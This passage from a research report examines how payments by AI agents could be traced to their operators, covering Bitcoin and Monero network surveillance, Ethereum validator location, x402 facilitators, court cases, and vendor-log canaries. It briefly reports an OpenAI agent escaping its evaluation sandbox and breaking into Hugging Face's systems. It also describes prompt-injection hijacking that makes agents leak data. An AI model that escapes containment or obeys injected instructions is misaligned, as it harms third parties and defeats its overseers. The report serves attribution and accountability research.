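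The high rate on the test network needs another explanation. Biryukov and colleagues were tracing senders whose IP addresses they had already listed, over short sessions, in a network about one-thirtieth the size of the real one. The average reachable node there had about 30 connections before the researchers added 50, so they held more than half of the total. Neudecker and Hartenstein used two monitors and had no list of addresses to start from.

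Real users also differ from test clients in ways that could hide a link. Neudecker and Hartenstein mention home routers, changing IP addresses and wallet services as reasons for doubt, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

A monitor that connects only to reachable nodes always attributes a payment sent from behind a home router to the wrong machine. The wrong machine may differ each time, so one person's payments may seem to come from several unrelated machines even if ledger analysis groups that person's addresses perfectly.

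Internet providers often change a household's IP address after a while, which has a similar effect over a longer time. Biryukov and colleagues needed an address to stay the same for one session, but Neudecker and Hartenstein pooled sixteen months of data. Someone whose address changed every month could appear under sixteen addresses, and no single one would stand out.

Wallet services cause a different kind of error. A service's server may send payments for thousands of customers, so a strong and stable link can lead to the service instead of the customer who made the payment. Koshy and colleagues still consider such matches valuable because someone could press the company for its customer records.

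The ledger groupings contain errors too. In every version of the grouping that Neudecker and Hartenstein tried, one huge group included addresses of the failed exchange Mt. Gox, and under some rules that group held as many as 92 million addresses. A group that mixes many people's addresses will not match one IP address, however good the listening is, so the low rate of agreement they found does not measure how often a network guess is wrong.

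For an AI agent, the set-up probably matters more than any of these averages. An agent that runs its own reachable node on a rented server, keeps one IP address for months and always pays from the same address would probably be among the exposed minority, because it lacks most of the traits that make home users hard to trace. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of the four studies reported separate results for such servers.

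### What still applies to Bitcoin today

The three older studies collected their data under trickle, so their success rates don't apply to current software. Biryukov and colleagues opened dozens of connections to each node to hear a transaction early, but the shared timer that Bitcoin Core adopted in 2018 removed most of that advantage. Koshy and colleagues used odd relay patterns, and their 2012 data can't show whether nodes still produce them.

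Juhász and colleagues believe that their model would work under the new rule with minor changes, but one of its assumptions is much less likely to hold. They assumed that a source connected to a listening machine would almost always announce its transaction within two seconds of the first announcement. In 2016 they described the new delays as averaging 5 seconds for incoming peers. If those delays are exponential, the source has only about a one-in-three chance of announcing within two seconds after another node announces first. An observer would have to wait longer and accept more candidates.

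Neudecker and Hartenstein's data are closer to the present, since most of their sixteen months fell after the developers changed the rule. Their filter would work differently now, though. When a node drew a separate delay for each monitor, both monitors hearing from it first and at nearly the same moment was some evidence that it was the source. A node with a shared timer announces to both at once, so their agreement would be almost automatic and therefore weaker evidence.

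Fanti and Viswanath's models and the developers' 2018 simulations together indicate that a listener can still identify some senders after these changes, though any single percentage is less likely to hold. Published measurements of how often a listener identifies real senders on today's Bitcoin network would be more useful, but the studies with live data all predate the timer.

### LinkingLion

Someone has been listening to the Bitcoin network on a large scale for years without publishing results. In *Inbound Connection Flooder Down (LinkingLion)* (2022), b10c, a pseudonymous developer who runs monitoring nodes, described months of very short connections arriving in quick succession under false software names. When these short connections stopped one morning in November 2022, one node's incoming connections fell from 115, the maximum, to 85.

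The developer b10c traced the connections to four blocks of IP addresses and named the unknown party behind them LinkingLion. *LinkingLion* (2025) reports that this party has been active in some form since 2018. It connects to many Bitcoin nodes and listens to their transaction announcements, which it could use to link new transactions to IP addresses. b10c suggests that it might be a blockchain analysis company collecting data for its products, but nobody has confirmed who runs it or why.

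One company, LionLink Networks, announces all four blocks, telling the rest of the internet where to deliver their traffic. Address registries list different companies as the holders. On 27 March 2024, LionLink Networks denied in a statement any involvement beyond announcing the addresses. In *Update on LinkingLion* (2024), b10c accepts the denial and regrets that the nickname sounds so much like the company's name. On the day of the statement, connections from two of the blocks stopped, and connections from a third fell from 200–400 a minute to about 100. Two days later, connections were increasing again. The drop may be connected to the statement, but b10c notes that a change of strategy or an ordinary outage could also explain it.

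In October 2025, LinkingLion still accounted for 3% to 5% of the data that b10c's nodes sent but only 1% to 2% of what they received, which is consistent with a party that mainly listens. On 5 December 2025, all connections from the original addresses to 18 monitoring nodes stopped simultaneously. Similar connections then appeared from addresses that other networks announce. On 8 January 2026, b10c again recorded connections from LinkingLion addresses, in a block discovered only the month before.

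This is good evidence that somebody has collected the data needed for a first-spy estimator over a long period. It doesn't show whether that party uses the data to guess where transactions originated, or how often any guesses are right. The haulage company wasn't recording when the agent paid, so a listener like this might be its only source of evidence about the payment's origin. The company would have to identify the listener, obtain the records and then rely on a method that no outsider has tested.

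### Anomalous peers on Monero

LinkingLion has also used its IP addresses on Monero, according to b10c, and that network has been studied more closely. *Friend or Foe?* draws on two days of traffic, from 2 to 4 June 2025, captured on unmodified Monero nodes in San Francisco, Amsterdam, Bangalore, Singapore and Sydney. Nearly all Monero nodes run the same software, so a peer that behaves differently stands out. Of the 13,050 peers the nodes connected to, 1,877 (14.38%) behaved anomalously.

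Among them are at least 1,582 that the paper attributes to a single entity, all with addresses in the space of LionLink Networks. Six address blocks there were full, with 254 peers each. Monero nodes regularly send each other lists of peers to help newcomers find connections. An ordinary list names peers from all over the internet, but 554 of the addresses in this space sent lists drawn almost entirely from their own few blocks. Another sign was a burst of about 23 messages testing a connection, after which the sender ignored normal requests. This pattern came from 501 addresses, all in the same space.

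Each oddity could have an innocent cause. Several users of one privacy service can seem to share an identity, and a research project surveying the network may open thousands of brief connections. The authors find it much harder to think of an innocent reason for so many of them to occur together in one company's address space. They concede that they have no confirmed labels for any peer and that anomalous behaviour isn't proof of malice. The addresses might also belong to far fewer than 1,582 machines, since their uniform behaviour suggests that many forward traffic to a small number of real nodes.

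The number of addresses also overstates how much the entity could observe. It had about 12% of the observed peers, but on average only 6.69% of the outgoing connections from the study's nodes. Monero nodes prefer outgoing peers from different parts of the address space, which probably explains the gap. Outgoing connections matter most because Monero's relay scheme first sends a new transaction over one of them. If a node chose among its outgoing connections with equal probability, the entity would be the first to receive about one in fifteen of its new transactions.

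Monero's contributors publish a list of addresses for nodes to block. In the study, using this list and raising the number of outgoing connections from 12 to 32 reduced the share of those connections that went to anomalous peers from 7.78% to 3.18%. The list covered all of the LionLink addresses but missed 734 of the 1,877 anomalous peers. The measurements describe the network in June 2025, and the operator could move to other addresses at any time. The study shows that someone was in a position to trace transactions but doesn't establish whether they did.

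### Why Ethereum's validators are easier to locate

The highest success rate on a live network comes from messages that aren't payments. Heimbach and colleagues ran four listening nodes from 7 to 10 May 2024 and located more than 15% of Ethereum's million-plus validators. They sent no false messages and broke no encryption, and each node cost about $100 a day.

An Ethereum validator must sign one vote on the state of the ledger, called an attestation, in every period of 6 minutes and 24 seconds, or 225 a day. Ethereum divides these votes among 64 channels so that nodes don't have to relay them all. By default, each node permanently relays only two channels, while a validator's votes go to a randomly assigned channel that changes each period.

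This division of labour exposes the validator. Suppose a node relays channels 12 and 13. It will pass on votes in those channels from validators all over the world, but it will normally send a vote in channel 40 only if one of its own validators cast it. About 62 of every 64 votes a validator casts, or some 218 a day, fall outside its node's two permanent channels. A listener who receives many of these votes by one validator from the same peer can be fairly sure that the validator runs on that peer.

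There are exceptions, because nodes sometimes join other channels briefly. Heimbach and colleagues therefore attributed a validator to a peer only if its votes were spread across the channels roughly as expected, and if they had received at least a tenth of all the votes it should have cast. They stayed connected long enough to analyse 4,372 peers, about half of the reachable network. They located validators on 52% of these peers and concluded that another 38% had none. In total they located about 250,000 validators, or about 161,000 excluding those on machines they identified as belonging to service providers.

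They had no list of true locations to check against either, but they could test whether the results were plausible. Validators on one machine should usually have the same owner, so the researchers looked for a shared staking pool (a service that runs validators with many people's money), a shared funding address or consecutive identification numbers. For three of the listening nodes, between 94% and 96% of the peers passed this test. At the one in Seoul, the few peers that failed held 19% of the validators located there. The check is indirect, but it is stronger than any in the early Bitcoin studies because the ownership clues don't come from the timing or routing of the votes.

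Payments lack several of the features that made this possible. A validator votes on a fixed schedule under one lasting identity, so a listener knows how many votes to expect and can combine the evidence from them. A payer may send one transaction and never use the address again. More importantly, every Bitcoin node is supposed to relay every valid transaction, whereas a vote can fall outside what a node is supposed to relay.

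An AI agent that pays every few minutes from one address would give a listener repeated messages from a lasting identity, but its payments would still look like everyone else's to the nodes relaying them. The Ethereum result is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could trace such an agent. The result also depends on the relay rules of May 2024. Even under those rules, the method failed on the 0.7% of peers that relayed all 64 channels, because no message they sent could fall outside the channels they relayed.

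## Who sends an agent's transaction to the network

Every method described so far looks for the machine that first sent a payment to the network. Many AI agents pay through another company's machines, so even perfect tracing would lead only to that company.

### Three routes to the ledger

An agent's operator can run a node and send the agent's transactions through it. The Bitcoin findings apply to this route if the ledger relays transactions the way Bitcoin does.

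Wallets typically use an RPC (remote procedure call) provider instead of running a node. A remote procedure call is a way for one program to ask another computer to carry out a task. The wallet signs the transaction on the user's device and sends it to the provider, whose nodes pass it on. MetaMask, an Ethereum wallet with more than 30 million users, depends entirely on one provider, Infura, for access to the ledger. *Time Tells All* points out that a listener who looks for the first node to broadcast such a transaction will find the provider's node. The user's device never joins the network, so no spy node can connect to it.

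In the third route, the agent signs a permission to move money, and a facilitator turns that permission into a transaction, submits it and pays the network fee.

| Route | Machine that submits the transaction | Sender on the ledger | Who sees the IP address the agent connects from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own node | The operator's node | The agent's address | The node's peers, if agent and node share a connection |
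| RPC provider | The provider's node | The agent's address | The provider |
| Facilitator | The facilitator's server, or an RPC provider that the facilitator uses | The facilitator's address | The seller's web server |

Some companies also hold wallets for their customers' agents. If the company's servers sign and submit the payments, even an RPC provider will see only the company's IP address.

### How an x402 payment reaches the ledger

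The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, uses the facilitator route. It takes its name from a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago for "Payment Required". Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, set out the sequence of messages. If the freight agent had bought its $25 file through x402, the purchase would have gone as follows:

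1. The agent requests the file from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, the currency, the ledger and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer $25 to that address and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks the signature and the agent's balance.
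5. The facilitator submits a transaction containing the authorisation to the ledger.
6. The facilitator reports that the payment has gone through, and the server releases the file.

The agent never has to contact the ledger's network during this exchange. It sends its messages to the seller's server, which deals with the facilitator, so the seller can record the agent's IP address, while the facilitator may see only the seller's. Both may learn what the agent was buying, since a payment request can include the item's web address and a stated reason (Stantchev, 2026, *Hardening x402*).

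x402 payments are nearly always in USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. On ledgers such as Base, x402 uses a type of USDC authorisation that anyone with a copy can submit (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*). The submitter's identity is therefore no evidence of who wanted to pay.

However, a facilitator doesn't hide the agent's address. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines x402 payments on Base, a ledger that Coinbase launched in 2023. The facilitator's address appears there as the sender of the transaction, but the ledger also records the address that signed the authorisation. The haulage company could still find the address that paid the $25 and group it with others by analysing the ledger.

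The company would lose the network trail to the agent's machine. A perfect listener would find the facilitator's server, and the ledger already contains the facilitator's address. Public lists match these addresses to company names. Ling and colleagues combined two such lists, which agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, and found 129 addresses that the 30 had used to submit payments on Base. Coinbase used 40 of the addresses and handled about 64% of the payments. For most x402 payments on Base, successful network tracing would therefore identify Coinbase as the submitter, which anyone can already look up.

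### Whether Base and Solana relay transactions openly

The tracing methods studied on Bitcoin also depend on nodes relaying transactions openly, but agents that use x402 mostly pay on other ledgers. In May 2026, Base accounted for 54% of x402 activity, Solana for 35% and Polygon for 10%, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

Base processes transactions itself and later posts a compressed record of them to Ethereum. Its official documentation describes a single active sequencer, the machine that orders transactions and builds blocks. Users submit a signed transaction to any node that accepts requests, or through a contract on Ethereum, and the sequencer includes it in a block. The documentation describes Base's peer-to-peer network as a way to spread new blocks. Other nodes receive all of a block's transactions together, after the sequencer has ordered them, so an observer can't use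 their arrival times to tell where each one started.

Base's technical specification *L2 Execution Engine* calls peer-to-peer networking "strictly optional" but recommends it for several purposes, including maintaining a pool of waiting transactions for sequencers to draw from. A network that followed this specification could pass unconfirmed transactions between nodes, and spy nodes might then be able to record them.

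Other documents suggest that Base doesn't work this way in practice. Chainstack's *Base transaction lifecycle* (2026), a guide from an RPC provider, states that Base has no public relaying of waiting transactions. The guide is not fully reliable, because it also calls an RPC endpoint the only way to submit transactions, while Base's own documentation describes a route through Ethereum. Optimism's documentation for the OP Stack, the software on which Coinbase first built Base, provides more support. An older version explains that a user's node forwards transactions to the sequencer over the web, and that nodes do not support relaying them to one another. Another page from Optimism describes entry nodes that accept transactions from the public and relay them within an internal network.

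Based on these documents, an outsider is unlikely to be able to trace payments on Base by running spy nodes. But the documents describe how the software should work, and none of them measures what nodes on the live network actually send. If the description is right, the first route also changes, because an operator who runs a node on Base would be sending transactions towards one company's machines. That company might learn the node's IP address, but thousands of strangers would not.

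Solana's design differs from both Base's and Bitcoin's. *Retrying Transactions*, a page in Solana's official documentation, explains that Solana has no mempool, the store of waiting transactions that Bitcoin and Ethereum nodes keep. Validators take turns as leader, the one that builds the next blocks, in an order everyone knows in advance. An RPC node sends a transaction straight to the current leader and the next one. The documentation contrasts this with Ethereum, where transactions spread randomly and broadly across the network.

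Until a leader processes the transaction, only the client and the RPC nodes that passed it on have any record of it, so a listener connected to every other machine on Solana would have no announcements to compare. A validator could presumably record which machines send it transactions during its turns as leader, but it would mostly collect the IP addresses of RPC providers, since the vast majority of users go through an RPC server. Some software sends transactions directly to leaders, and a leader might then see the payer's own connection. This is an inference from the design, and no study cited here has tested it.

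*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* treats all the ledgers that x402 uses as having centralised sequencers and no public mempool. The documentation for both Base and Solana supports the claim about mempools. The claim about sequencers fits Base but not Solana, where many validators take turns producing blocks. The lack of a public mempool matters more for tracing, because it removes the open relay that the first-spy estimator depends on.

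### Watching the connection to an RPC provider

A user's device and the RPC provider still exchange data over the internet. *Time Tells All* examines what an observer on that path could learn. The observer might be an internet service provider, an employer or a government with access to a border router or an internet exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. It only watches the traffic and cannot read the encrypted messages, but it can see which IP addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they send.

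The observer needs access to internet infrastructure, but no help from the wallet, the RPC provider or the ledger. The paper acknowledges that this access makes the observer far more powerful than someone who runs spy nodes. The haulage company could rent a thousand computers and still have no access to an internet exchange.

The method works because wallets check on their payments soon after the ledger confirms them. An observer can use the timing of this traffic to estimate when a payment went through, then find the addresses that paid at about that time on the ledger. A single payment leaves many candidates, because an Ethereum block held about 153 transactions on average in August 2024 and the observer has to consider three blocks, or some 460 transactions. If the observer sees several payments from the same connection, few addresses fit all of them.

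The researchers tested this with 90 simulated users in Sydney, Zurich and Nanjing, who copied the payment habits of real users on the ledger. Over two weeks in March and April 2025, the simulated users sent 1,099 transactions on an Ethereum test network. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if it produced a single address and that address was correct.

| Network | Payments observed per user | Success rate |
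|---|---|---|
| Ethereum test network | 3 | 96.80% |
| Ethereum main network | 3 | 95.33% |
| Bitcoin test network | 4 | 97.70% |
| Solana test network | 4 | 96.58% |

The result for Ethereum's main network comes from only 100 transactions. The researchers calculated from ledger data that the method should also work on the main networks of Bitcoin and Solana, but they did not send real payments there. They reported the weakness to 12 developers of wallets and ledgers. Seven confirmed it, and three were still investigating.

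These figures are much higher than the success rates for listening on Bitcoin's network, but they measure the chance of finding one user's address once the observer has recorded enough payments from that user's connection. The researchers placed their own routers on the path, whereas a real observer would miss any traffic that took a different path. Many home users change IP addresses before they have made three payments, and several people behind one office router can look like a single user, in which case the method finds nobody. The researchers consider it an open problem to identify users who hide their IP address behind a VPN or Tor, services that pass traffic through other machines.

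The haulage company would also have to search in the opposite direction from the observer. It has an address and wants the connection, whereas the observer starts with a connection and finds the address behind its payments. The company would need an observer who had recorded many customers' traffic, including the consultancy's, before anyone knew there was a reason to look. Even then, the agent's single $25 payment would match hundreds of addresses and might match hundreds of connections.

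### Agents that pay often

The success rates above apply only to people who transact rarely. The study classes users as "normal" if they have less than a 1% chance of making a payment during the period the observer has to search. On Ethereum this period is three blocks, or 36 seconds. Under the study's assumption that payments arrive at random at a steady average rate, the limit is

−ln(0.99)/36 ≈ 0.00028 payments per second,

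or about 24 a day. In August 2024, 99.97% of Ethereum users were below it. An agent that buys one report a week would count as a normal user, but an agent that pays for data every few minutes would not.

Frequent payers are harder to single out because their addresses appear in the ledger during almost any period. When the researchers tested senders above the limit, the observer had an average of about 17 candidate addresses after three payments, and the right one was among them 99.60% of the time. A busy agent would therefore gain some protection, but narrowing the whole of Ethereum to 17 addresses would still help an investigator a great deal. The haulage company, for example, could check whether its one suspicious address was among the 17.

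The study included no AI agents, and agents may differ from wallet users in ways that affect the result. A wallet automatically checks on a payment so that it can show the user a confirmation. An agent's custom software might check at other times, or not at all. An agent running on a rented server with a fixed IP address would give an observer more payments to compare. An agent that pays through x402 sends its authorisation to a seller and leaves a facilitator to submit the transaction, so it may never produce the traffic that the method relies on. Similar results are reasonable to expect for an agent that pays a few times a day through an ordinary wallet, but the 95% figure is not evidence for or against the method working on other kinds of agent.

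### What x402's payment count measures

The network trail of an x402 payment ends at the facilitator, so it would help to know how many agents use x402, and the ledger seems to show this. In July 2026, Ling and colleagues published a count of 136,708,672 x402 settlements, or completed payments, on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments came from 491,587 addresses and totaled $44.1 million. The average was about 32 cents, far less than the freight agent's $25 purchase.

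The researchers then examined where the money came from and where it went. They grouped addresses that seemed to belong together and sorted the payments into three categories.

| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient were in the same linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
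| Unattributed | The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The first two categories add up to 84.98%. Much of this came from a few campaigns. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. In another campaign, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

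Such payments cost the payer almost nothing because facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Inflating the count can also raise a service in public rankings, which sort by completed payments, and help the promoters of some tokens, who point to high counts. When Coinbase began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments started its largest sustained fall. The timing supports the idea that free payments had encouraged the volume, although some of the campaigns shut down in the same month.

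The 84.98% figure does not depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the addresses. If every group based only on shared funding turned out to consist of independent parties, the share would still be 72.38%. The researchers regard only the fictitious payments as proven to be manufactured, because an internal payment might reflect a company's genuine business with its own customers, recorded on the ledger for bookkeeping.

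The number of payments therefore doesn't measure the number of independent agents, and the number of addresses isn't much better, because anyone can create thousands of them. The unattributed payments came from 457,400 addresses, about 93% of the total, so most addresses were outside the busiest groups. A statistical model that the researchers trained on human judgements classed 87.82% of those 457,400 addresses as behaving like manufactured traffic. The researchers present this as a rough estimate, because real agents are also automated and repetitive, and the people who supplied the judgements may have shared the same wrong idea of what a real agent looks like.

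The ledger also doesn't show whether an AI model chose to make a payment. A script that pays on a timer leaves the same record as an agent that compares ten sellers first.

### Why shared funding does not prove common control

Tracing an agent through the ledger involves the same problem of grouping addresses. If 200 paying addresses all received their first money from one source, one operator may be running 200 agents. The source may also be a company that provides wallets for agents and funds all its customers' wallets from one central account, or an exchange, which sends money to thousands of unrelated customers from the same few addresses. On the ledger, a legitimate wallet company and a group set up to make fake payments can both appear as one source paying many wallets.

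Ling and colleagues therefore do not treat shared funding as proof of common control. They excluded exchanges and other services whose payments go to addresses across the ledger, and linked wallets only if their funder dealt almost entirely with one group. For the largest groups, they also looked for independent signs of a connection. In one group, 70% of the paying addresses made their first x402 payment on the same day. In another, the recipient returned money to the funder 16 seconds after the funder sent money to a paying address. Even so, the researchers do not claim that a single party controls each group.

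On Solana, where the data was less detailed, one source provided the first money for 56.59% of 227,133 paying addresses. This shared funding doesn't show whether these roughly 128,500 addresses belong to one operator or to thousands of customers of one company.

The haulage company's analyst might find that the address behind the $25 payment always receives its money from one other address. If that address is the consultancy's own account, the analyst is one step from identifying the operator. If it is a wallet company's central account, hundreds of unrelated businesses may share it, and the analyst has found only a company that might know the customer's name.

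## From an IP address or wallet to a responsible operator

A successful network trace would give the haulage company an IP address and a time. Public registries show which company holds each block of IP addresses, so anyone can usually tell whether an address belongs to an internet provider or a hosting company. Only the provider's or hosting company's private records show which customer was using the address when the agent paid.

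### What an IP address identifies

| The address belongs to | Who holds the next record | Whom the record identifies | Why that may not be the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home or office connection | The internet provider | The subscriber | Anyone using the connection could have run the agent |
| A rented server | The hosting company | The customer who pays for the server | The customer may run it for someone else |
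| A VPN exit, the machine through which a VPN service sends its customers' traffic | The VPN service, if it keeps records | A VPN customer | Many customers use the same exit at once |

The haulage company would have to supply the exact time of the payment because internet providers reassign addresses. Some providers also put many customers behind one address at once, so they need the connection's port number to tell those customers apart. A listener may not have saved that number.

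Providers generally release a customer's name only when the law compels them to. According to the law firm Jaburg Wilk, a copyright owner in the United States who finds an IP address that shared a film files a lawsuit and subpoenas the internet provider. The provider then notifies its customer and identifies them to the owner. The haulage company could try something similar, but it would have to act before the provider deleted its records.

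A hosting company has a billing name for each server's customer, and often the IP addresses from which the customer logs in to manage the server. But the name may be false, and investigators would have to trace a login address through another company.

A VPN exit often looks like any other rented server, because VPN services rent servers too. The hosting company would name the VPN service as its customer. The VPN service could name one of its own customers only if it had kept records of who was using that exit at the time, and some services advertise that they keep no such records.

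A wallet can also be linked to a name only through someone's records, such as an exchange's customer file. Jiang (2026) argues in *Crypto Money Laundering* that the core weakness of existing money-laundering law is its reliance on trusted intermediaries such as exchanges. If no intermediary was involved, there may be no customer file to request.

### When the customer is not the operator

Even an accurate customer record may identify the wrong party, because different people may deploy, instruct and fund an agent. The consultancy might have hired a freelance developer who built the agent and rented the server in their own name. Or it might use a platform that runs thousands of customers' agents on servers the platform rents, so the hosting company's customer is the platform. Some hosting companies also sell through resellers and know only the reseller's name.

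In these cases the customer probably knows who the operator is, so the haulage company can ask for another set of records. Each request takes time and may need a court order, sometimes in another country.

Hijacking is harder to deal with. An attacker can take control of an agent without touching its server, by putting an instruction in something the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that finds such an instruction on a web page and starts sending out private data. In a case like this, the records may all correctly show that the machine sent the payment and that the customer rented the machine and deployed the agent. But the customer never asked for the harmful act, and the attacker's name doesn't appear in any of the records.

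If a rival had posted a hidden command telling the freight agent to publish the quotes, even a perfect trace would lead the haulage company only to the consultancy. The company would still have found the party able to switch the agent off. Whether the consultancy should also pay for the damage is a separate legal question. Chocron and colleagues class hijacking as unintentional harm by a benign operator, but say this does not settle whether the operator is responsible.

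### Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales

US courts have considered whether an internet subscriber is the wrongdoer mostly in cases about shared films. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, the owner of the film *The Cobbler* sued over copies shared through BitTorrent, a system in which users exchange pieces of a file. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the owner first sued an unnamed defendant identified by an IP address, then learned that the subscriber was Thomas Gonzales. His connection served an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use it.

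On 27 August 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, upheld the dismissal of the case. Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018) summarises the reasoning: several people and devices may be able to use one IP address, so a plaintiff must allege "something more" than the subscriber's status for a court to reasonably infer that the subscriber copied the film. The court also rejected the argument that Gonzales had contributed to the copying by failing to police the connection, because the film's owner had not alleged that he intentionally encouraged or induced it. The film's owner had to pay Gonzales's legal fees.

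Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *IP Address Subscriber Isn't Liable for Copyright Infringement* notes that the copyright owner admitted it lacked enough information to identify a specific person as the infringer.

IP addresses can still be useful evidence after the ruling, which concerns what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a civil copyright case. The copyright owner had already obtained the subscriber's name. But a company with no other evidence would get stuck at that stage. *How Do You Know It Was Me?*, a comment in the *Cardozo Law Review*, points out that a plaintiff is not yet entitled to discovery, the process that forces the other side to hand over evidence. If a court applied the same reasoning to the freight case, the haulage company would need some further fact about the consultancy, such as a contract to write freight reports, before it could demand the agent's logs.

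### United States v. Sterlingov

The prosecution of Roman Sterlingov combined IP addresses with many other records. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, which pools customers' bitcoin and pays it out again so that the ledger no longer shows whose money went where. In 2024 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to launder money and of breaking money transmission laws, and the court sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. He maintains that he was a customer of Bitcoin Fog, not its operator.

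*Sterlingov Appeal* (L33tz and Baydakova) reports on the appeal hearing in May 2026. It is critical of the prosecution but describes the prosecution's evidence in some detail. One IP address had been used to log in to an account in Sterlingov's own name at Liberty Reserve, a currency exchange service that has since closed, and to accounts that dealt with Bitcoin Fog. Prosecutors pointed out that some of the logins were only a minute apart. In one case, the user logged in to Sterlingov's account, then to an account linked to Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's account again. Defence experts answered that the address probably belonged to a VPN, in which case strangers could have shared it.

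One judge asked how the government's expert could call it "likely" that one person had made all these logins. The judge wanted to know how often such overlaps occur by chance and found no figure in the record.

That figure matters a great deal. Imagine 500 people who use the same VPN exit and each log in to a currency exchange once a day at a random time. For any one of these logins, the expected number of other people who log in within a minute before or after it is

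499 × 2/1,440 ≈ 0.69,

because a day has 1,440 minutes. The chance that at least one uninvolved person does so is about one half. If only two people share a home connection, the chance is 1 in 720. A one-minute gap is therefore strong evidence on the home connection and almost none on the VPN exit. Repetition would change this. The expected number of uninvolved people who are that close on two separate days is 499/720², or about 0.001, as long as their login times are independent.

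The prosecution had also traced transactions from Sterlingov's financial accounts to the purchase of Bitcoin Fog's domain name. On the day of the purchase, someone logged in to an account associated with the mixer from an IP address in Gothenburg, where Sterlingov lived. The prosecution's expert had also traced 36 bitcoin from an account in Sterlingov's name at the exchange Mt. Gox, through several addresses, to Bitcoin Fog, although the defence disputed this tracing.

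The courts accepted the evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* describes a ruling of 29 February 2024 in which the trial court admitted the blockchain analysis under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service sufficiently reliable, despite the doubts raised at the hearing.

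The ledger contains no names, so investigators had to link their blockchain analysis to a named account to identify Sterlingov. His lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told L33tz and Baydakova that Sterlingov became a suspect because he had registered at Mt. Gox under his real name, though Ekeland has an interest in presenting it that way. The Department of Justice left out the role of customer records when it said after the sentencing that the trial had shown that law enforcement can identify the owner of a Bitcoin address by analysing the blockchain.

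Defendants will probably keep disputing the link between a machine or account and a person. In September 2026 a cybersecurity consultant went on trial in Manhattan, accused of stealing about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. The defence argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. An AI agent can act without anyone at the keyboard, so a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to show who had set it up and what they had told it to do.

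Neither *Cobbler* nor *Sterlingov* tested an inference drawn from a ledger's network traffic. In *Sterlingov*, the IP addresses came from account logins, where the service receives the user's connection directly. A first-spy estimate could also name a machine that only relayed the payment. The judge's demand for a baseline would be hard to meet, because success rates on today's Bitcoin network are largely unknown.

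### What the victim and the model vendor each know

Many agents also leave records with the company that runs their AI model. Operators often rent access to a model from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the agent sends the vendor a request each time it needs the model to make a decision. The vendor logs each request under a customer account. Chocron and colleagues base their method of agent attribution on these logs.

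The victim and the vendor each see only part of the event. The haulage company sees the forum post and the payment, but not the requests to the model that led to them. The vendor has the requests and the account, but doesn't see what the agent did outside its systems. Even if the haulage company guessed the right vendor and complained, the vendor would have no efficient way to find one session among the many it was running at the time.

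Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with an intrusion in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The agent's origin became clear only when the two investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

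This case was easy in some ways because the same company supplied the model and ran the agent, and it was already investigating. A vendor with thousands of outside customers might see nothing unusual in the freight agent's requests, because collecting haulage rates and writing a report is ordinary work.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process, but argue that this approach won't keep up with agents, which can cause many incidents quickly. The argument seems reasonable, though they support it mainly with forecasts of how many businesses will use agents and with the growing backlog of reported software flaws, rather than with a count of unsolved agent incidents.

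### Finding an agent by what it reads

The proposed method connects the two halves by putting a recognisable signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. It has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, chooses one or more canaries and places them where the agent will find them.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the content, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
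3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match.
4. The vendor warns or suspends the customer behind a matching account, or passes the result on for legal process.

The simplest canary is a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number. The freight agent writes a report every week, so an investigator might expect it to buy from the same seller again. With the seller's help, the investigator could add the name of a fictitious firm to the next file. If the agent passed the file to its model, the name would appear in the model vendor's log. Vendors would answer only authorised parties, so the haulage company couldn't request a search of the log on its own.

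In tests where nobody tried to remove the strings, the vendor's search recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's replies to a hacking agent. Ordinary processing sometimes removed a string before it reached the model, for instance when another model first summarised a web page. A malicious operator could also destroy an exact string by rewriting everything the agent reads.

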